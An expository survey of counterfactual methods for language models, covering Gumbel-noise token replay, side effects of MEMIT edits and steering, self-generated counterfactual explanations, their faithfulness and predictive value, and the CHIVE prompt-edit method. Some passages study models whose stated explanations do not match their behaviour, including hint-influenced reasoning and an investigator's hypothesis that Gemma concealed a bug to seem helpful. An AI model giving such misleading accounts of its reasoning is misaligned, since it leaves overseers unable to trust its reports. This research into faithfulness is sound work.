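Suppose the only possible tokens are "Paris" and "Rome". The original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, the edited model gives it 0.4, and the original model wrote "Paris". Using log-probabilities as logits, log Z is zero. Here are two possible results of the sampling:

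| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original totals for "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.50 and −1.00 |
| Inferred noise for "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.86 and 1.40 | 0.86 and 0.20 |
| Edited totals for "Paris" and "Rome" | −0.06 and 0.89 | −0.06 and −0.31 |
| Replayed token | "Rome" | "Paris" |

Both samples fit the observed "Paris", but in the first one "Rome" came close to being chosen, and the edit is enough to change the output to "Rome". Over many samples, the edited model still writes "Paris" in 57% of replays. The edit only lowers the chances of "Paris", so any noise that makes the edited model write "Paris" would also have made the original model write it. The edited model writes "Paris" with probability 0.4 and the original model with probability 0.7, and 0.4 divided by 0.7 is 0.57.

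### Other noise models fit equally well

The 57% depends on the assumption that the original and edited models share the same Gumbel noise. If each model instead has its own independent noise, the observed "Paris" gives no information about the edited model's draws, and the edited model still outputs "Paris" in 40% of cases.

One could also assume that the original and edited models use the same random number in opposite ways. Let r be a random number between 0 and 1. The original model writes "Paris" if r is below 0.7, and the edited model writes "Paris" if r is above 0.6. Both write it only when r is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the edited model would repeat an observed "Paris" in 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, of cases.

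| Original → edited | Shared Gumbel noise | Independent noise | Opposite noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" → "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| "Paris" → "Rome" | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| "Rome" → "Paris" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| "Rome" → "Rome" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Share of observed "Paris" that survives | 57% | 40% | 14% |

In every column, the original model writes "Paris" 70% of the time and the edited model 40%. Running either model forwards measures only these rates, so the counterfactuals are non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of forward data can determine which column is right.

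Oberst and Sontag give an example in which the answer depends on the arbitrary order of a list. In a version adapted to tokens, a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a change to the model makes them 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A common way to sample is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the one at a random point. If the original model picked B, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, that stretch belongs to C if the tokens are in alphabetical order, but to D if C and D are swapped. Getting C is also odd because the change made C less likely and left B's probability unchanged.

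Haugh and Singal (2022) propose a more cautious approach in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*. They compute the lowest and highest answers that any noise model consistent with the known probabilities could give. In the two-city example, these are 14% and 57%. Narrowing that range for the observed "Paris" requires an assumption about the noise.

### The case for Gumbel noise

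Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their noise model is a choice and give two main arguments for it. One is a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If the original model picked token i, a replay may switch to token j only if the change raised j's probability by a larger factor than i's:

p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ.

Gumbel replay has this property because it reuses the same noise, so each token's total changes only by log(p′/p), apart from a constant that all tokens share. Token j can overtake token i only if its log(p′/p) is larger, which rules out the odd switch from B to C. With only two tokens, 57% is also the only answer consistent with stability, because the edit made "Rome" more likely and so an observed "Rome" can never turn into "Paris".

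With three or more tokens, stability does not determine a single noise model, as Haugh and Singal show. They also argue that stability can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment changes the probabilities of a bad, a better and the best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still permits a "bad" outcome with treatment, because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell.

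Nor does Gumbel noise keep the output as close to the original as possible. Lorberbom and colleagues derive the probability that both versions of the model pick token i:

1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)),

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the change, and the sum is over all other tokens j. Suppose "Paris", "Rome" and "Milan" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an edit swaps those of "Rome" and "Milan". The formula gives 1/2.6, or 0.385, so an observed "Paris" survives in only 77% of replays, even though its probability hasn't changed. In the rest it turns into "Milan". A noise model designed for this pair of distributions could keep "Paris" every time, but Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single noise model does this well for every pair. They suggest training the noise model to suit the purpose, for example to make estimates of a treatment's effect less variable.

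Ravfogel and colleagues' other argument comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people choose. In this model, each option has a fixed strength plus a random fluctuation, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The fluctuations are independent and all follow the same distribution. If there are more than two options and the choice probabilities follow a softmax, that distribution must be Gumbel under Thurstone's model.

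This still assumes that sampling follows Thurstone's model. Sampling from a point on a line doesn't fit that model, yet it produces the same text with the same probabilities. The theorem also concerns a single set of strengths, so it can't show that each token keeps its own noise when the model changes. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the argument as "an appeal to precedent". It makes Gumbel noise a reasonable default, and anyone reporting results based on it should state the assumption.

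### Side effects of changing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to test whether common ways of changing a model affect only what they are meant to affect. They compared an original and a changed model in each of these cases:

- MEMIT, a method that edits a fact by changing MLP weights, moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. A separate edit moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
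- Steering shifted the hidden states of LLaMA3-8b to make it more truthful.
- Another form of steering changed hidden states in both models so that those for men's biographies had the same average and spread as those for women's.
- Instruction tuning turned LLaMA3-8b into its chat version.

For each pair of models, the researchers took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens, and replayed the continuations with the changed model. Few of these sentences concern museums, koalas or gender, so a precise change should leave most of them unchanged. Replay suits this test because it reproduces the original sentence word for word when the change has no effect on the logits. With fresh draws, the two sentences would differ even if the model had not changed.

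They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to the text's length. The MEMIT edits were the most precise, with distances of 10–15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed unrelated sentences more.

The printed examples suggest that the damage from MEMIT is uneven. For each of the two edits, four of the five sampled sentences were unchanged and the fifth changed a great deal. The koala edit altered a sentence about a moth, originally described as "native to south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America", so that it described the moth as native to Switzerland and Italy. An edit about where one animal lives may have also affected what the model generates about another, but a single sentence isn't enough to establish this.

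A small change in the model can produce a large distance. Once one token differs, every later token depends on a different context, and the rest of the sentence can diverge. The distance therefore depends heavily on how early the first difference occurs. In one replay of the chat version, an Egyptian weightlifter became an Egyptian squash player. In another, the two versions gave an academic different careers, both wrong.

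### The Louvre in Rome

Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 outputs from the original GPT2-XL that mention both the Louvre and Paris, to see how the Louvre edit would change them. After replay, 54.6% placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

Other details often changed along with the city. In one original sentence, a man called Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the replay, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. The new founder could come from the model's ordinary associations with Rome, since a pope fits the city better than a Frenchman, or he could be a side effect of the edit. Replay alone can't distinguish between these explanations. One could type "Rome" into the original model's sentence, replay the rest without the edit, and see whether the pope still appears.

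The 45.4% does not measure the edit's failure rate, because Ravfogel and colleagues selected sentences in which the original model had written "Paris". The inferred noise therefore tends to favour "Paris", the same effect that led 57% of replays to keep a word with a new probability of 0.4. This effect is small if the original model almost always wrote "Paris". Three of the thirteen prompts already contained the word, including "While in Paris, I attended a guided tour of the". An edit can't remove "Paris" from a prompt, so some of these sentences may have kept the word for that reason alone.

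### Storing the draws

Researchers who control the sampler can record the random draws instead of inferring them. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick and saves the state of the random number generator at each position, so it can later regenerate the noise for the whole vocabulary. Reusing only the original seed would give each position the wrong random numbers if the replay started partway through the text.

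This removes much of the doubt about the noise model. In a hospital, nobody knows how chance turns a treatment into an outcome, but a sampler is software, and this one uses Gumbel noise by design. The replay is therefore exactly what this program would have written. It still depends partly on the sampler, because the same language model with a different sampler would produce the same range of texts but could have different counterfactuals.

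Chatzi and colleagues changed a word in a model's output and had the model generate the rest again. In one story by Llama 3 8B, Captain Lyra finds a golden island, loses everything and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and used fresh random draws, the story diverged after a few words. Reusing the original draws kept the next sentences almost the same, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Since the draws were the same, the name must have changed the model's probabilities enough to alter the ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words, from a captain "forever haunted by the what-ifs" to one "forever lost at sea".

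They also replaced single words in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B. Replayed text was closer to the original than text generated with fresh draws. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, they replaced Gumbel noise with sampling from a point on a line, which doesn't guarantee stability. These replays were less similar to the original than those with Gumbel noise, but still more similar than fresh text. So how much a word seems to matter for the rest of an answer depends partly on the sampler.

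In a test for bias, Llama 3 8B generated census records for 114 fictional people. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random draws. For most men, income stayed the same or fell, and for most women it stayed the same or rose. This pattern wasn't visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income. Rerunning each record many times with fresh draws could also estimate the average effect, but replay does so with less random error and also estimates the effect for each person. Only the individual estimates depend on the noise model, because the average income under each version is the same for every noise model.

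### When the same token means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that replay preserves tokens rather than their meaning. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. Replay is then used to work out what the model would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Because the model chose "2" before, replay makes it more likely to choose "2" again, even though that choice is now reckless rather than cautious.

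Their alternative describes each action by a feature such as caution. It infers the noise behind that feature and then chooses a fitting action in the new scene. This needs only samples from the model, not its logits, but someone (or another language model) has to decide which features matter.

They compared the two approaches on 250 biographies, using GPT2-XL and the steering method for gender. With token replay, the most probable profession after the change differed from the original in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for their method. They consider this a weakness of token replay. The criticism is fair for the adventure game, because the numbers are only labels. Whether it is fair for the biographies depends on the question being asked, since a method that holds the profession steady would hide any effect that steering for gender has on people's jobs.

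The choice matters more when a model acts in an environment, because the environment adds randomness too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends replay to agents, to estimate what would have happened if the user had given a different instruction. It reuses the agent's noise and trains a neural network to infer the environment's noise from what the agent did and what happened next. It then simulates how the environment would have responded to the new actions. The result is only as good as the model of the environment, which, unlike the sampler, can't be looked up.

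### Replaying text that a person wrote

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the method to student essays in *Gumbel Machine*. They want to show students an improved version of their own work that still resembles it. Their system infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's essay, changes the prompt to ask for a higher score, and generates a new version by taking

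argmaxᵥ (ℓᵥ + β × Uᵥ).

A larger β keeps the new version closer to the student's. On student summaries, with Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task, replay raised similarity to the original from 0.324 to 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the intended and actual scores fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. The trade-off was steeper on longer essays, where similarity rose from 0.224 to 0.477 and agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404. Four teachers compared replayed rewrites of 50 summaries with those of a model simply told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the student's 62% of the time, but they didn't find it more useful overall.

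These rewrites aren't counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The main tests set β to 0.1 or 0.05, but true replay requires a β of 1. With a smaller β, replaying the noise under the original prompt may not return the original essay. McNichols and colleagues also infer the noise with a shortcut that finds draws that fit the essay but doesn't sample them from the exact posterior. In the example with two cities, the shortcut would never give "Paris" negative noise, although the exact posterior does so about 24% of the time.

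More fundamentally, the student wrote the essay without a sampler, so there were no random draws to recover. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge this and call Gumbel noise "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure". The inferred noise records how the essay departs from the language model's predictions. That is useful for imitating a student's style, but it doesn't explain why the student chose those words.

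### Where the logits come from

When a model did write the text, replay can separate the effect of a change on that particular output from the effect of random sampling. A fresh run can't do this, and an average over many runs doesn't describe a single sentence. But replay takes the logits as given, so, like the posterior over prompts, it would give the same result for any models with the same probabilities. The inferred noise can't distinguish such models either, because it depends only on the logits and the observed tokens.

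Replay shows that the koala edit was enough to change the moth's stated home from Mexico to Switzerland, given the assumed noise, but it doesn't show how. MEMIT changed weights in layer 13 of GPT2-XL, and an investigator would have to trace how that change affected the logits for "Mexico" and "Switzerland". Activation patching could help. For example, the investigator could restore the original output of one later component at a time and replay the sentence with the same noise. If "Mexico" returned, the edit's effect would depend on that component, but the investigator would still have to find out what it computes.

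## Asking a model what would have changed its answer

Replay requires the model's logits. With a chatbot, it is easier to ask what would have changed its answer. The model then has to do the backward step itself, from an answer it did not give to an input that leads to it. The reply is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, where "counterfactual" has its looser meaning of any changed input.

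Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Early studies mostly checked whether the suggested change flipped the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also checked whether a smaller change would have been enough.

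### Measuring the smallest change

They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, three yes-or-no tasks:

- Does a person earn more than $50,000, given their age and education?
- Does a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors?
- Does a patient have heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol?

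Each task has fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they ran every model on every input. This gave them each model's complete decision boundary, which separates the inputs it answers with "yes" from those it answers with "no". Ordinary text has far too many possible inputs for this, so nobody can be sure which change is the smallest that would flip the model's answer.

They then asked the model to revise each input so that it would have given the opposite answer, and ran the revised input in a new conversation. The explanation is valid if the answer flips. To measure the size of a change, they used Gower's distance d, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages over the features. The excess distance of a valid explanation is

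d(original, suggested input) − d(original, nearest input that flips the answer).

Mayne's blog post, also titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, but would predict a low risk at 110 or below. "I would have predicted low risk at 110" and "I would have predicted low risk at 80" are both valid, but the first gives the boundary, while the second shows only that it lies somewhere between 80 and 135. A doctor given the second answer can't tell whether a modest reduction would change the prediction. If blood pressure had a range of 100 and were one of four features, the second answer's excess distance would be (30/100)/4, or 0.075.

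### Changes that are too large or too small

The models could usually give a valid explanation or a small change, but not both. These are the results for o3:

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean excess distance, asked for any change | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Mean excess distance, asked for the smallest change (valid answers only) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly minimal, asked for any change | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
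| Exactly minimal, asked for the smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When asked for any change that would flip its answer, o3 gave a valid one every time, but its changes were much larger than necessary. Their excess distance was 0.50, which with four features is like needlessly moving two of them from one end of their range to the other. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This explanation is true, but it fits almost any way of judging house prices, because a model that used only area would rate the house as expensive, and so would a model that used only the number of bathrooms.

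When asked for the smallest change to its input that would change its answer, o3 gave a valid response only about 40% of the time. Across the seven models, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. An invalid explanation is worse than an uninformative one, because a doctor who lowered the patient's blood pressure to the suggested level would not change the prediction.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. An unstable boundary could make the task impossible, so they asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings. Of the suggestions that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50. The arithmetic wasn't too hard for the strongest models either, since those trained to reason picked the closest of four inputs 98–100% of the time.

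The most likely remaining explanation is that the models can't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the boundary as some other model's and didn't consider how it would answer the revised question itself. Explicitly telling it to consider this raised its validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for predicting text about the world, but not for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

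### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary if it helps someone predict how the model will answer related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

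Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation and kept only those to which the explanation implies an answer. They then measured two properties:

precision = fraction of these questions for which the reader's inference matches the model's answer,
generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

If a reader can infer answers to four of the ten questions and three of those answers match, precision is 75%. The other six questions don't count. Generality matters because an explanation can be precise but apply to very little. "All birds can fly" implies answers about many more animals than "eagles can fly" does.

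On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, human readers found that explanations had a precision of 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were about as precise as those written afterwards. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

An explanation can be convincing and still lead to wrong predictions. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains pork, which people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat. The explanation is correct and makes sense, but when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "no". Across the study, the correlation between an explanation's plausibility rating and its precision was only 0.01–0.02. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because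 the correlation between different people's ratings was almost 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour any more predictable.

### Explanations of longer answers

Precision is harder to define when the model writes free text, because a reader can't predict the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into short pieces, such as "include the key event" and "include quotations". If a new article contains all these elements, precision is the fraction of them that appear in the model's summary.

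With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81–0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51–0.59 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain decisions that depend on knowledge. The difference may have other causes. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so an explanation that lists this as something the model will do scores well even if it contains nothing specific to the model. For medical questions, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. A new detail can also rightly change the advice. If someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, a model may recommend stopping the supplement instead of warming up for longer.

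### Prediction with and without an explanation

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

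Language models acting as readers gained far more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often, because the models could apparently decline to guess, while the volunteers had to guess every time. On one type of yes-or-no question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

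Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets, such as patient records, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answers. The study reports the gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain:

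(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 4–11 percentage points.

This is compatible with the failures on the smallest-change task. To predict the answer for a similar patient, a reader only needs to know which side of the boundary that patient falls on. An explanation that blood pressure was the main reason helps with this, even if the model couldn't have identified 110 as the boundary.

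Some explanations also mislead predictors, which the average doesn't show. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, and the stated principle doesn't explain that pattern.

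### How the type of explanation matters

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the explanations models write for their own answers with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that influenced the answer. Hong and Roth found these parts by altering pieces of a passage and measuring how the model's answer to a question about it changed. They then put the result into words, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini used each explanation to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions.

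| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped much more here than an explanation written afterwards, whereas Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in their earlier study, had found little difference between the two. This is probably because both questions in this task concern the same passage, so reasoning about the passage can reveal the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already included the fact that the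 passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which made it easy to predict that the model would find no answer.

Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the model by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, not about Llama.

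Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Models' advantage in explaining themselves was statistically significant in all five families, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained after the swap. The explanations mostly conveyed why a capable model might give that answer, which is useful as long as the target model reasons in a typical way.

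### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward self-prediction, one could reward it directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict what they would answer without the cue. This raised the second model's score for detecting a cue's influence by 35 points, but the same kind of training improved predictions on general follow-up questions by only about 2 points. The larger gain also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer, so the models may mainly have learned to report one kind of influence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on a different set of experiments, which did not consistently make their explanations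 more predictive either.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict the results of experiments on their hidden states. The target model stays fixed, and a copy of it, the explainer, learns to answer questions about it. In the main experiment of this kind, the target is given "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its hidden states at one token position, over a block of layers, with a state from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer is given the text, the location of the replacement and the inserted vector, and has to predict whether the target's answer will change, and to what.

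In a second experiment, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. This resembles asking for a self-generated counterfactual, except that the researchers choose the change and the explainer only has to predict its effect.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching: exactly correct | Removing the hint: exactly correct |
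| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted vector | 59.9% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen, and Llama was better than Qwen on both tasks when Llama was the target. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

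The patching scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers balanced the data so that about half of the patches left the answer unchanged, so an explainer that always predicted "no change" could get close to 50% if it had the target's current answer. The location of a patch also helps predict whether the answer changes. In the test data for Llama, patches at the last token of the city's name changed the answer 94% of the time in the first eight layers but only 27% of the time in the last eight. An explainer can learn such regularities from examples without access to the target's hidden states.

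Qwen lost only 4.1 points without the inserted vector, and it still did better than Llama did with it. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore can't come from reading the inserted state. Qwen may simply be better than Llama at predicting Qwen's answers. The same could be true of the hint task, where the explainer can succeed by answering the question as if the hint weren't there.

A third experiment provides better evidence that the explainers read hidden states. Li and colleagues trained them to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B from the vectors alone. Llama scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen and 59 for a method that copied the description of the most similar known feature. The gap between Llama and Qwen was wider on complete hidden states, which were not in the training data. Llama's descriptions predicted where a state would be active with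 a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen's. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, did about as well as the target. Performance therefore seems to depend on whether the explainer represents information in a similar way to the target, not on whether it is the same model.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong mechanism

An explanation that leads to wrong predictions must be wrong or incomplete, unless the model's answers vary at random or the reader misapplies the explanation. But an inaccurate explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose Huang and colleagues' small addition model came with the explanation that it adds the digits from right to left and carries where necessary, as children learn to do. A reader who believed this would correctly predict about 98% of the model's answers, even though the model makes little use of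 the ones digits when it works out the first digit of the answer.

Better questions can expose some wrong explanations. If a model relies on age but its explanation cites blood pressure, the explanation will predict the model's answers well as long as older patients also have higher blood pressure. Comparing patients of the same age with different blood pressures would expose the error. No question can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer to every input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the assumption, common in tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. It objects that even one model can give different answers to the same input from run to run.

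The comparison of explanation types also shows why predictive value is a poor measure of faithfulness. The influential sentences were identified by changing the input, so there was causal evidence that they mattered. The models' written reasoning was not tested this way, yet it led to better predictions. Hong and Roth say they do not take better predictions as evidence that self-explanations are faithful.

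Predicting the result of activation patching is a stricter test, because two models that give the same answers can respond differently when someone changes their hidden states. An explainer that reliably predicted many such results would have information about the target's internal organisation. However, a prediction such as "the answer would change to Italy" doesn't show which attention heads carry the city's name forward, or how later layers turn it into a country. The explainer could also have learned the correct result from regularities in its training data. Researchers can check any single prediction by running the patch, and Li and colleagues recommend doing so when the stakes are high.

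## Editing the prompt and rerunning the model to find a behaviour's cause

Investigators can test what would have changed a model's answer by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, rather than relying on the model's own account. Choosing the edit is hard because a long prompt contains hundreds of details, and most edits either do nothing or change the answer for an obvious reason. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated method that starts from unexpected responses to real prompts and works back to whatever in the prompt caused them. Adam Karvonen, who also led the work on activation oracles, built CHIVE with three colleagues.

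### Four steps from a behaviour to its cause

CHIVE has the full prompt, so it doesn't need to recover it. It searches in four steps for the part that caused the behaviour.

1. It runs the target model 30 times on each prompt. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, and the rest are tasks with system prompts or tools.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are on a scale of 1 to 5. CHIVE continues if the score is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the responses. The investigator then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
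3. The investigator thinks of possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model responds another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each response. This gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge reads the record of the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10. For evaluation data, CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

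The judge works independently of the investigator but is the same model, so the two may share blind spots. Each such investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

CHIVE works backwards only when it proposes possible causes for a behaviour, which are a language model's guesses. It tests every guess by running the target model forwards. Some of the causes it finds are small. For example, one model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

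### A function with misleading names

In another case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, usually after describing these steps correctly.

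| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
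| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The names "max" and "min" suggest the highest and lowest results, although the function uses them differently. Changing either name removes most of the error, so the error seems to depend on both. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, cause the same mistake somewhat less often. The rest of the script makes no clear difference.

### Why the measurements count as ground truth

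Each investigation produces measured rates and a written explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues treat only the rates as ground truth. The fall from 87% to 3% is a fact about how Gemma responds to two prompts, regardless of who proposed the edit or why. Chance is also unlikely to explain such large changes. If an edit had no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two sets of 30 responses would differ by at least 50 percentage points in fewer than 1 in 7,000 comparisons. With sets of 10, which CHIVE uses to save money when it generates training data, a difference that large would occur about 4% of the time.

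Interpreting the results requires judgement. In the randomNum case, the investigator considered whether Gemma had noticed the bug but kept quiet to seem helpful. It rejected this because Gemma still made the mistake 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, perhaps because Gemma had been somewhat reluctant to point out the bug, or because the request made it read the code more carefully. The 43% figure stands under either reading, but the investigator's verdict of "refuted" is doubtful. An explanation can also leave out causes the investigator never thought to test.

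To turn the measurements into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues write claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between, which would include the one about the request to look for bugs. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

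They then remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict, such as those about a story in which almost any rewording changes the heroine's name from Sarah to Anna. They also remove edits that change several things at once or whose effect another agent could not reproduce from a description. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

### Testing tools that read hidden states

These claims can be used to test tools meant to help explain behaviour. A second language model, the predictor, reads the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also call one tool up to five times. The tool reads the target's hidden states and is an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder with a short label for each feature. If a tool reveals why the target behaved as it did, the predictor's estimates should be more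 accurate with the tool than without it.

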